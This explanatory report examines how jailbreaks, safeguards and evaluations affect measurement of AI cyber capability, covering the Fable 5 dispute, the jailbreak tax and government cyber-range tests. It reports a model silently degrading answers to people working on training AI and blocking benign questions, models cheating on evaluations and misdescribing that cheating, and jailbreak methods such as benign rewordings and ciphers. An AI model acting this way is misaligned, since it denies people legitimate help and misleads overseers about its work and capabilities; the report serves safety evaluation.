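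Refusals are not always visible. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model silently gave worse answers to people who asked for help with training frontier language models. After a backlash, the company switched to openly passing these requests to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A tester who didn't know about the original safeguard could easily have mistaken the worse answers for a lack of capability. Even with the open version, a measurement can be wrong if the tester records Opus 4.8's answer as Fable 5's.

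Many jailbreak benchmarks do not try to separate these explanations, because they are meant to measure how much safeguards weaken. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 264 harmful prompts, first as written and then with known jailbreak techniques applied. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of about 7.6 percentage points that the benchmark calls the resilience gap.

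Three of the larger models produced fewer unsafe responses under attack than before it. These models may have been robust, but Maple and colleagues also suggest that they may have misunderstood the altered prompts, or refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. A model that misunderstood the prompts would score well without good safeguards. The researchers therefore recommend reading such scores alongside capability scores, since a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe".

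### The alarm argument

The administration based its case against Fable 5 on the inference that a breach of the safeguards exposed the danger behind them. David Sacks described the finding as a jailbreak of the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). The security writer Bruce Schneier similarly wrote that Fable 5 had guardrails to keep people from using it for cyberattacks, but "that restriction was bypassed within days" (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*).

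Spelled out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The safeguards block a class of tasks because the model is dangerous at them.
2. Testers obtained output from that class.
3. So the jailbreak exposed the dangerous capability.
4. So the released model is as risky as the unrestricted one.

The opening premise is true of only part of what Fable 5's classifiers block. Anthropic prohibits some uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging power and water systems, because they help attackers far more than defenders. It would block these even if Fable 5 were no better at them than older models. It blocks other work, such as penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission, because the classifiers cannot verify who is asking or whether they have permission. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such work until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts.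 This class also includes tasks at which Fable 5's model is unusually dangerous, such as finding flaws that other widely available models miss.

Anthropic also blocks some kinds of requests that it believes are mostly harmless. The week Fable 5 launched, a writer for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the safeguards routed the question to a weaker model. Soon afterwards the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic later adjusted its biology classifier to block far fewer benign requests. A jailbreak that got Fable 5 to explain protein during launch week would have produced output from a blocked class, but nothing dangerous.

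It is less clear whether the Amazon researchers obtained output from the blocked class, because that depends on whether the class is defined by the request or by the information released. The request to fix code was probably outside the class, but the patches revealed information that Fable 5 had refused to give when the researchers asked for a security review. The demonstration exploit is stronger evidence that they obtained blocked output, if the model wrote it without much human help.

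Even if the output did come from the blocked class, the jailbreak may not have exposed a dangerous capability. It may have reached only the safety margin, which exists because some harmful requests look milder than they are and would get past a cut-off set exactly where harm begins.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above 30, while the developer thinks real danger starts at about 70. A request to look for simple flaws scores 35. Someone rewords it, the score falls to 25, and the request goes through. If the same trick also takes ten points off a request for a chain of exploits, that request falls from 90 to 80 and the classifier still blocks it. The jailbreak works only on requests that score between 30 and 40, well below the level at which the developer thinks real danger starts.

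Anthropic puts every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 in this minor category. To prove the company wrong, testers would have to apply the same technique to requests near the dangerous end of the scale. The best tasks would be those that Brown and colleagues recommend, which weak models fail and a helpful-only model completes. A high J on such tasks would mean the technique had given access to the dangerous capability.

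Officials can reasonably reply to the safety-margin argument that the developer itself judged the blocked requests to be risky. Anthropic had decided that Fable 5 should not review code for security flaws, and had publicly warned about the underlying model's cyber abilities. Once testers got past the block, the company's explanation that the block had been wider than necessary was convenient. Outsiders could not easily check it, because Anthropic published its detailed list of what the classifiers should and should not block only after the dispute was over. If a developer can decide after each breach that only the margin was breached, no breach will ever count as a safeguard failure.

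This reply justifies putting the burden of proof on the developer, but it does not establish that the output was dangerous. A developer blocks a request when it judges the risk too high to allow automatically, and even a small chance of harm may be too high. Officials were entitled to treat the breach as a warning and to ask for evidence that it was limited to borderline requests. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models provides such evidence, but only for the flaws in the report.

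The final step is to conclude from an exposed capability that the jailbroken model is as risky as the unrestricted one, and this requires much more evidence. In the worked example, the jailbroken model completed 40 tasks and the unrestricted model 70. For the risks to be equal, J would have to be close to C across the whole range of harmful tasks. Attackers would also have to reach that level with little effort and avoid the monitoring that can get their accounts closed.

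A good universal jailbreak can meet the condition about success rates. By late 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the forbidden information they extracted was about as accurate as that from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. An official therefore had some precedent for fearing that Fable 5 might one day become as risky as Mythos 5. But Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and the Amazon report is not known to contain one.

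### When a reworded request counts as a jailbreak

Much of the public argument in June was about whether Amazon had found a jailbreak at all. Katie Moussouris said it had not, telling The Atlantic that the result was just "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Researchers disagree about what must happen for a jailbreak to succeed, so their definitions do not settle whether Amazon's request counts as one. Maple and colleagues define a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to bypass safeguards and elicit outputs that the system would normally refuse to provide. Amazon's request fits this definition fairly well if the relevant output is the location of the flaws, but badly if it is a repaired program, which Fable 5 would normally provide.

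*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, under which a jailbreak succeeds only if the response contains explicitly malicious content that meaningfully advances harmful behaviour. A response that agrees to help but provides nothing useful counts as a failed jailbreak. By this standard, the patches would not count as successes, and the exploit might count only if it could help someone carry out an attack.

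Anthropic has used both a narrow and a broad definition of a jailbreak. When another researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, a spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities, such as developing bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. The researcher had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, but the company said separate classifiers enforced its strongest protections. Anthropic's June 30 announcement uses the broad definition, which covers any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, including minor jailbreaks that reach only the safety margin. The Amazon finding would be a minor jailbreak under the broad definition but would not count as one under the narrow definition.

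The argument for calling Amazon's request a jailbreak is that safeguards exist to control what users obtain, whatever words they use. If Fable 5 declines to review code because the answer would reveal flaws, a reworded request that reveals the same flaws defeats the purpose of declining. An innocent-sounding request still counts, since an attacker would naturally choose one. An easy rewording counts too, because a safeguard that an everyday phrase can bypass is weaker than one that only an elaborate attack can bypass.

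The counterargument is that the answer to nearly every useful request about code can be misused, so a definition that ignores the purpose of the request would count ordinary programmers as jailbreakers. Someone who wants only a bug fix, asks for one and gets it has not bypassed anything. On this view, Fable 5 was wrong to refuse to review the code, and the request to fix it merely avoided a false alarm.

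Both sides could accept that Fable 5 was inconsistent in refusing the review but allowing the fix, since the two involved much the same work. Anthropic could remove the inconsistency by allowing the review or by blocking the fix. Moussouris's argument supports allowing the review, but Anthropic chose to block the fix with its new classifier.

The definition of a jailbreak matters when officials tell a company to fix "the jailbreak" or when a company pays researchers for finding one, but it does not change the risk. Testers can measure J for the words "fix this code" and subtract B whether or not they call the words an attack. If the difference is close to zero, calling the request a jailbreak does not make the output more dangerous, and if it is large, an attacker gains just as much from a polite, legitimate-sounding request as from an obvious trick.

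### Attacker effort

J depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. Even though almost any safeguard will withstand one clumsy attempt, a team of experts with months to work will get past most of them. A safeguard's strength is therefore better expressed as the effort needed to reach a given J than as a single success rate.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could measure this. Specialists first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of a red team then tries to get them answered, and the developer plots the hours spent against the number of requests fulfilled. The developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the version without safeguards). The grade therefore compares J with C, which would be equal under a perfect universal jailbreak.

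The developer does not ban the red team's accounts during this exercise, because constant bans would leave the testers little time to look for jailbreaks. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned an account and adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new one, which a separate team measures. This avoids the problem in OpenAI's 2025 work with UK AISI, where testers worked with account bans switched off and nobody published an estimate of how much the bans would have slowed an attacker.

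UK AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, by how long its expert testers took to find a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests for help with biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes and the later one more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. Both attacks worked about equally well, so final success rates alone would not have shown the improvement.

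How the testers spent that time matters as much as the ratio. They broke the earlier system quickly because its weakness was already public, so they only had to find and apply it. For the later system, they had to invent a new technique. If someone had published that technique, the next attacker might also have needed only minutes, until the developer fixed the weakness. A measurement of effort should therefore separate the work of discovering a jailbreak from the work of using it. Anthropic proposes scoring these as discoverability and ease of weaponization.

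The 40-fold figure comes from biology and probably overstates progress in cybersecurity. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended areas, and UK AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily elsewhere. UK AISI suggests that misuse is easier to block without inconveniencing honest users in areas where few requests are benign. Many cyber requests are benign. UK AISI also warns that it measured how readily a model complies, not whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

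Safeguard strength is also a poor guide to capability. When UK AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition, it found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is none). Resistance seemed to depend mostly on how much work the developer had put into the model's safeguards. Whether a jailbreak takes ten minutes or seven hours, the model may be good or bad at hacking.

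Comparing effort also helps to reconcile the findings about Fable 5. Within two days of the launch, Amazon's researchers found wording that got some simple flaws fixed. Other testers had spent thousands of hours in total looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful work, and had not found one. CAISI's praise would be reasonable if it referred to that wide range. The officials would have had good reason for alarm if Amazon's wording had given access to the same range.

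Estimating risk from hours of effort is harder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk. Seven hours of work might deter someone acting on impulse but would hardly deter a foreign intelligence service. Clymer and colleagues try to relate the two with a model of how long novices would keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed. Some of the model's inputs come from surveys of experts, because developers cannot run an experiment to measure how long criminals would persist.

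## How much capability a jailbroken model keeps

When testers jailbreak a model to measure its capability, the jailbreak itself can lower the model's score. Many jailbreaks surround a request with extra instructions, or disguise its text so that a classifier does not recognise it. The model then has to work out what the user wants before starting the task, and may also have to write its answer in an unusual form.

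Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the jailbreak tax. They express it as a share of what the model normally achieves:

relative loss = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when asked plainly, and 60 when the same questions are wrapped in a jailbreak. The relative loss is (80 − 60) / 80, or 25%, and the absolute loss is 20 percentage points, so it matters which figure a study reports.

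A jailbroken model can fall short of its full capability (J below C) because its safeguards still block some requests, or because it does worse on the requests it accepts. The tax is meant to capture only the drop in quality. Measuring it requires knowing how well the model does when nothing blocks it, which is hard to find out for tasks it normally refuses. To avoid this problem, researchers have mostly used harmless questions or models that do not refuse.

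### The first measurements

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) suspected in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that published jailbreaks were less useful than their inventors claimed. Many papers had counted a jailbreak as a success whenever the model did not refuse. On a scale from 0 to 1, this method rated answers an average of 0.48 higher than human graders did.

Souly and colleagues then ran two experiments with 37 jailbreaks to separate a model's willingness to answer from its ability. They sent 313 forbidden requests to Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained away its refusals. Dolphin would have answered anyway, so if a jailbreak made its answers worse, the cause had to be lost ability. They also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in safeguarded models tended to damage the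 answers most. The researchers pointed out that someone who wants help hacking a website needs a jailbreak that leaves the model's coding ability intact.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the name "jailbreak tax" and the formula. The researchers took mathematics and biology questions with known answers and made models refuse them, either by instructing or training the models to refuse, or by rewording the mathematics questions to be about bombs. They then jailbroke each model and compared its answers with those it gave before the refusals were introduced. They excluded questions that a model still refused after the jailbreak.

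Across eight attacks, the loss in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Under the most damaging attack, a Llama model that normally solved about 94% of grade-school maths problems got less than 10% of its answers right. How often an attack overcame refusals did not predict how much it reduced accuracy. Simply telling the model to ignore the instruction to refuse restored its full accuracy, so the added refusals did not cause the loss.

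Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger Llama models lost about as much capability as smaller ones, and that harder maths problems did not bring larger losses. A year later, a study of newer models suggested that losses do vary with model size and are larger on harder problems.

### The 2026 study of Claude models

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, ranging from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five multiple-choice science tests chosen to cover biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards, including participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme and government testers.

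A real attacker would try several ways of asking a question, so the researchers tried ten prompting strategies with each jailbreak and kept the best score. They did the same for the normal score. No strategy was best in more than about a fifth of cases. Using only one strategy would have made most jailbreaks appear to reduce the model's capability by several percentage points more than they did.

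The table gives accuracy in per cent for the weakest model and for Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it answers. The figures for jailbroken models are averages over all 28 jailbreaks, and the losses are calculated with the formula above.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken | Loss |
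|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 39.5% | 92.4 | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 33.0% | 89.9 | 87.8 | 2.3% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 31.7% | 71.9 | 67.4 | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 30.2% | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0.0% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 31.1% | 97.0 | 73.2 | 24.5% |
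| Average | | | 33.1% | | | 7.7% |

Most of Opus 4.6's loss comes from one test, CloningScenarios, without which its average loss would be about 3.5%. The loss also depends on the thinking budget. At its ordinary setting, the same model lost about 11% on average. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort still beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, on every test.

Jailbreaks reduced stronger models' accuracy less, partly because those models were better at reading disguised text. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, and Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers mostly reduced accuracy only slightly on models stronger than Haiku. Across all 28, jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt tended to reduce accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly).

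Losses were also larger on tests that required more reasoning. To estimate how much each test depended on reasoning, Zhu and colleagues compared a model's best score with its score when it had to answer immediately. Thinking first added only about 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio but 25 on GPQA Diamond. Across all the models, jailbreaks lowered scores by an average of 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. The researchers call the pattern suggestive because it rests on only five tests, which also differ in subject and length.

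The 2026 results may disagree with the 2025 results because the attacks were different. The most damaging attacks in 2025 used another AI model to rewrite the prompt, while those in 2026 were fixed templates, mostly ciphers. More capable models can decode ciphers more easily, but that skill helps little when a rewritten prompt leads them away from the original question. The tax may therefore be falling partly because most of the 2026 attacks were ciphers.

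An attacker needs only one jailbreak that works, so the capability lost with working jailbreaks matters more than the average loss across all 28. Most of the 28 do not beat Anthropic's current classifiers. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the strongest attack in the study, got at least 92% of a set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers on each of three models, yet Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy at maximum effort. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer arguing that its model is safe to release should not rely on jailbreaks making the model less capable.

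All four researchers work at Anthropic, and they tested only Anthropic's models. They withheld the full jailbreak templates to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly. The conclusion is inconvenient for the company, though, because it removes one reason to think that a jailbreak of its best models would do little harm. The researchers expect the trend to hold for other developers' models but recommend checking.

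### From exam questions to hacking tasks

Multiple-choice tests probably understate the loss in hacking, where tasks rarely come with a list of possible answers. WMDP questions have four options, so guessing alone gets about 25% right. Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1% on that test, a loss of 33%. Counting only the points above guessing, it fell from 57.2 to 30.1, a loss of 47%. Several of the prompting strategies also showed the model the answer options in plain text, so it could make an informed guess even if it had failed to decode the question.

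They are also much longer. In a preliminary experiment on longer work, Zhu and colleagues gave an AI agent open-ended biology tasks that required using tools and delegating parts of the job to other agents. They used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, so refusals should not have affected the scores. Without a jailbreak, it scored 58.6%. Under nine of the jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40% of that score, several times its loss on the multiple-choice tests. The loss ranged from 1.7% under the mildest jailbreak to 75.6% under the harshest.

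The 40% figure is rough, partly because each condition covered only 30 tasks. When the researchers used their ciphers unchanged, the agent decoded the instructions once and then did everything else in plain text, which a monitor would have noticed. They therefore told it to keep all its messages in cipher, but it still left between a quarter and three-quarters of them readable, depending on the cipher. A jailbreak that kept everything hidden might have reduced capability more, while one adapted more carefully to agents might have reduced it less.

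Earlier evidence on agents was more reassuring for testers. Nikolić and colleagues cite AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of harmful agent tasks. Jailbreaking reduced performance little on that benchmark, but its creators tried only one jailbreak method.

Zhu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that small errors may add up over a long task. If an attack on a computer network takes 20 steps and all of them must succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the attack about 82% of the time (0.99 to the 20th power). If a jailbreak lowers its success on each step to 95%, it completes only about 36% of attacks. A relative drop of 4% per step therefore reduces the number of completed attacks by about 56%. This calculation exaggerates the effect because real agents can notice a mistake and try again, but it shows why a short test may be a poor guide to performance on a long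 one.

A jailbroken model's failure at a long hacking exercise could falsely reassure officials, because another attacker might get further with a jailbreak that impairs the model less.

The closest study of cyber tasks, *Breaking the Code* (2025), asked AI coding agents to write malicious programs or complete unfinished ones, and checked whether the resulting code ran as well as whether the agents refused. In one set of results, 49% of the programs the agents returned were harmful, but only 28% compiled and ran without error. Calculating a jailbreak tax from these figures would require a comparison with the same agents working normally. The jailbreak may have made the code worse, or the agents might have made as many mistakes in a harmless program of the same difficulty.

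The jailbreak probably reduced Fable 5's capability only slightly. The prompt "Fix this code" is short and in plain English, the kind of wording that reduces a capable model's performance least, although nobody has published a measurement for this prompt. The flaws in the Amazon report were simple, which the researchers' choice of test material explains better than any loss of capability from the wording.

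### A jailbreak prompt that did no damage

A jailbreak can leave a model's capability intact. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026), Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues checked whether the jailbreak they used throughout their research had weakened the model. They had no unrestricted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they used a jailbroken one to estimate how much safeguards help. If the jailbreak had weakened the model, their estimate would have been too low.

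Suppose the result of an experiment is 30% with safeguarded answers, 35% with jailbroken answers and 50% with unrestricted ones (these numbers are invented). Researchers who compared only the safeguarded and jailbroken answers would conclude that the safeguards reduced the result by 5 percentage points, when they actually reduced it by 20.

To check, they gave the model 20 harmless chemistry tasks, once with the jailbreak prompt and once with a very similar prompt that left out the jailbreak. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 8. The average was 2.85 (±0.04) with the jailbreak and 2.75 (±0.04) without it, so the score was about 4% higher with the jailbreak. If these margins are standard errors, as they are elsewhere in the paper, the improvement could easily be chance.

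The result is good evidence that this prompt did not noticeably weaken this model on written chemistry procedures. It is not an independent check of the 2026 Claude study, because several of the researchers also worked at Anthropic, and it covers only one prompt and a much older model. But the method takes little effort, and any government tester could copy it by running a jailbreak on harmless tasks before relying on it for harmful ones.

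### Correcting a score for the loss

A measured loss can be used to make a rough estimate of a model's full capability from its jailbroken score. If a jailbreak removes a share L of normal performance, dividing the jailbroken score by (1 − L) recovers the normal score. For example, a model that completes 45 of 100 hacking tasks under a jailbreak with a 10% loss would have an estimated full capability of 45 / 0.9, or 50 tasks.

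Estimating how much hacking capability a jailbroken model loses from its loss on harmless tasks is reasonable if testers used the same model, jailbreak and thinking budget, and if the harmless tasks closely resemble the hacking tasks. Repairing ordinary bugs in a large program would be a fair match for finding security flaws in one, but a biology exam would be too different.

If the tester used a published figure for the loss, the estimate would depend more on which figure they picked than on how the model had performed. The 45 tasks become 49 with the 7.7% average loss for Opus 4.6, 67 with the average for Haiku 4.5, and 75 with the 40% loss from the agent experiment. Some estimates would be impossible. With a 40% loss, a model that completed 70 of 100 tasks would have an estimated capability of 117 tasks, more than the test contains.

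Refusals also distort the calculation. Suppose the model refused 30 of the 100 tasks and completed 45 of the other 70. Its success rate on the tasks it attempted was 64%, or 71% after correcting for a 10% capability loss. Applying the same correction to its 45% success rate on all 100 tasks gives only 50%, because that rate counts every refusal as a failure of skill. Even the 71% estimate relies on the assumption that the refused tasks were no harder than the rest.

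The correction does nothing on the hardest tasks, because a score of zero stays zero when divided by any number. If a model could normally complete a long attack but the jailbreak makes it fail every time, no formula can recover its normal success rate from that score. These are often the tasks that worry officials most.

The original score may also be too high. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) examined 23 problems from Cybench, a collection of hacking-competition challenges. Under the study's ordinary conditions, every pass on five of them came from cheating. One problem had ten passes, none of them genuine, and correcting that count for a 40% loss would raise it to about 17.

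Testers who want to know what an attacker could do with a particular jailbreak should not correct the score, because the attacker would suffer the same loss. The correction matters only for estimating the model's underlying capability, which testers can measure directly if they have a helpful-only version. Removing refusals may itself slightly reduce capability. Kaunismaa and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version altered to stop it refusing, using the same 20 chemistry tasks. The altered version scored 0.81 and the original 0.87, a loss of about 7%.

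## Measuring cyber capability with the safeguards removed

Testers don't need a jailbreak if the developer gives them a version of the model with fewer safeguards. That version's success rate on hacking tasks is a direct estimate of C, with no jailbreak tax to correct for. CAISI and UK AISI test leading American models this way under voluntary agreements with developers.

### What the developer switches off

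In practice, the developer may remove only system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, and leave the model's refusal training active. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese model with three American ones, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CAISI tested the American models' hacking skills under these conditions. None of them was a helpful-only model, so they could still refuse tasks they were able to do. CAISI's scores for them may therefore be a little below C.

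UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that developers let the institute disable their cyber classifiers so that it can measure a model's full ability. Until the summer of 2026, AISI also routinely gave models open internet access in cyber tests, because a human attacker would have it.

A model on its own only produces text, so testers build an agent around it. A program repeatedly runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. A long attack produces more text than the model can take in at once, so UK AISI has the model summarise its work so far, and the agent continues from the summary.

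### Puzzles, exploits and simulated networks

Many of the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. A program can check the flag, so testers can run hundreds of attempts. UK AISI grades its challenges from beginner to expert. No model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

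ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that CAISI uses, covers a narrower skill. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The top result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Because the patch reveals where the flaw is, ExploitBench measures a model's ability to exploit flaws but barely tests its ability to find them.

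Real attacks involve many such steps in a row, so UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with a foothold inside and needs 32 steps to take over the whole network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

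In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure is poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

With 3 successes in only 10 attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 11% and 60%. The following month UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, since no model had completed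 that range before.

The ranges are also easier than many real targets because nobody defends them and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

That limits what the result can show, because many developers' safety policies concern harder targets. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, found that most of its members' policies treat a fully or mostly automated attack as a sign of serious danger. Several specify a well-protected target, and Meta's refers to a company network with every patch installed and extra checks at login. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluations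 include active defenders, and UK AISI has said it is building ranges with monitoring and live responses to attacks.

### Computing budgets

Testers have to decide when to stop an agent that has not yet succeeded, usually by setting a token limit. For recent models, that limit can change the result as much as the choice of model.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the study with the security company Irregular, found that until late 2025 raising the token limit rarely helped. Older models got stuck or lost track of what they were doing. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

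The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. UK AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. A test that stopped at 2 million would make that model look much less capable. The increase from 2 million to 50 million is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds a little over 5 percentage points. If the pattern continued, 100 million tokens would bring the rate to about 35%.

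Small token budgets affect long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could finish in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

UK AISI also measures a model's time horizon, defined here as the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Across models released over the past year, the horizon also appeared to grow about 60% faster with the higher limit. An official who relied on the lower limit would have underestimated both the current danger and how fast it was growing.

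*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) recommends that testers publish a curve of performance against budget instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is only a lower bound. Mythos Preview, for example, was still improving on The Last Ones at the limit of 100 million tokens.

The curve also depends on the rules of the test. In the cyber tasks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and could keep trying if it had not. That seems fair for hacking, since attackers usually find out whether an attack has worked. But without this feedback, an agent might give up on a task it could have finished.

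Token budgets are hard to compare because evaluators count tokens differently. CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens for its capture-the-flag challenges, compared with UK AISI's 50 million tokens. CAISI's total includes every token the model writes, plus 23% of the new tokens it reads and 2% of all the tokens it reads, including those it has seen before. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 1 million are new, would have a weighted total of 200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000, or 830,000. It would still be within CAISI's limit after processing more than 20 million tokens.

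Runs with large token budgets are fairly cheap. UK AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, or 535 runs. At $10 each, that would cost about $5,350, which a government can easily afford. A criminal interested in one target could easily afford a few runs too, so there is little reason to think the high-budget scores are unrealistic.

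### Refusals and cheating in the transcripts

After the runs, testers read the transcripts, which record everything the agent wrote and did. A failed run may contain a refusal or a broken tool. In an early case study, UK AISI searched 6,390 transcripts for such problems and found both.

A successful run can mislead too, because the agent may have cheated. Some agents look up the answer online or attack the software that scores the test instead of the intended target. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported that every model it checked tried to cheat without being prompted to. According to The Decoder, the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These figures include failed attempts, and they are minimums because the AI system that searched the transcripts may have missed some.

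More capable models did not consistently cheat more. UK AISI suspects that the rate depends heavily on how each developer trained its model.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When UK AISI's researchers questioned models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. The institute therefore has people review the transcripts behind its published capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results.

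CAISI has found models cheating successfully in its past coding and hacking tests. NIST warns that such cheating is so infrequent that reading a sample of transcripts may not catch it, and that reading all of them by hand takes too long. CAISI searches the transcripts with an AI tool and has people confirm what the tool finds.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Testers don't need a developer's cooperation to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and ran it on its own servers. The table compares GLM-5.2's success on two hacking tests with that of the three American models.

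| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag challenges |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Mythos Preview was clearly the best at building exploits, but GPT-5.5 did at least as well on the challenges. An official's view of which model looks most dangerous therefore depends partly on which test results they read.

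CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall cyber capability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. UK AISI placed GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap may be wider for long attacks. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average, while Opus 4.6 had completed 16 steps in UK AISI's April test.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended on how the tester described the task. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it 10 ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working exploits without stating any criminal aim. An attacker would therefore not need a jailbreak to get this help, as long as the request didn't mention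 a criminal aim.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, made by Moonshot AI, before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network. The model completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

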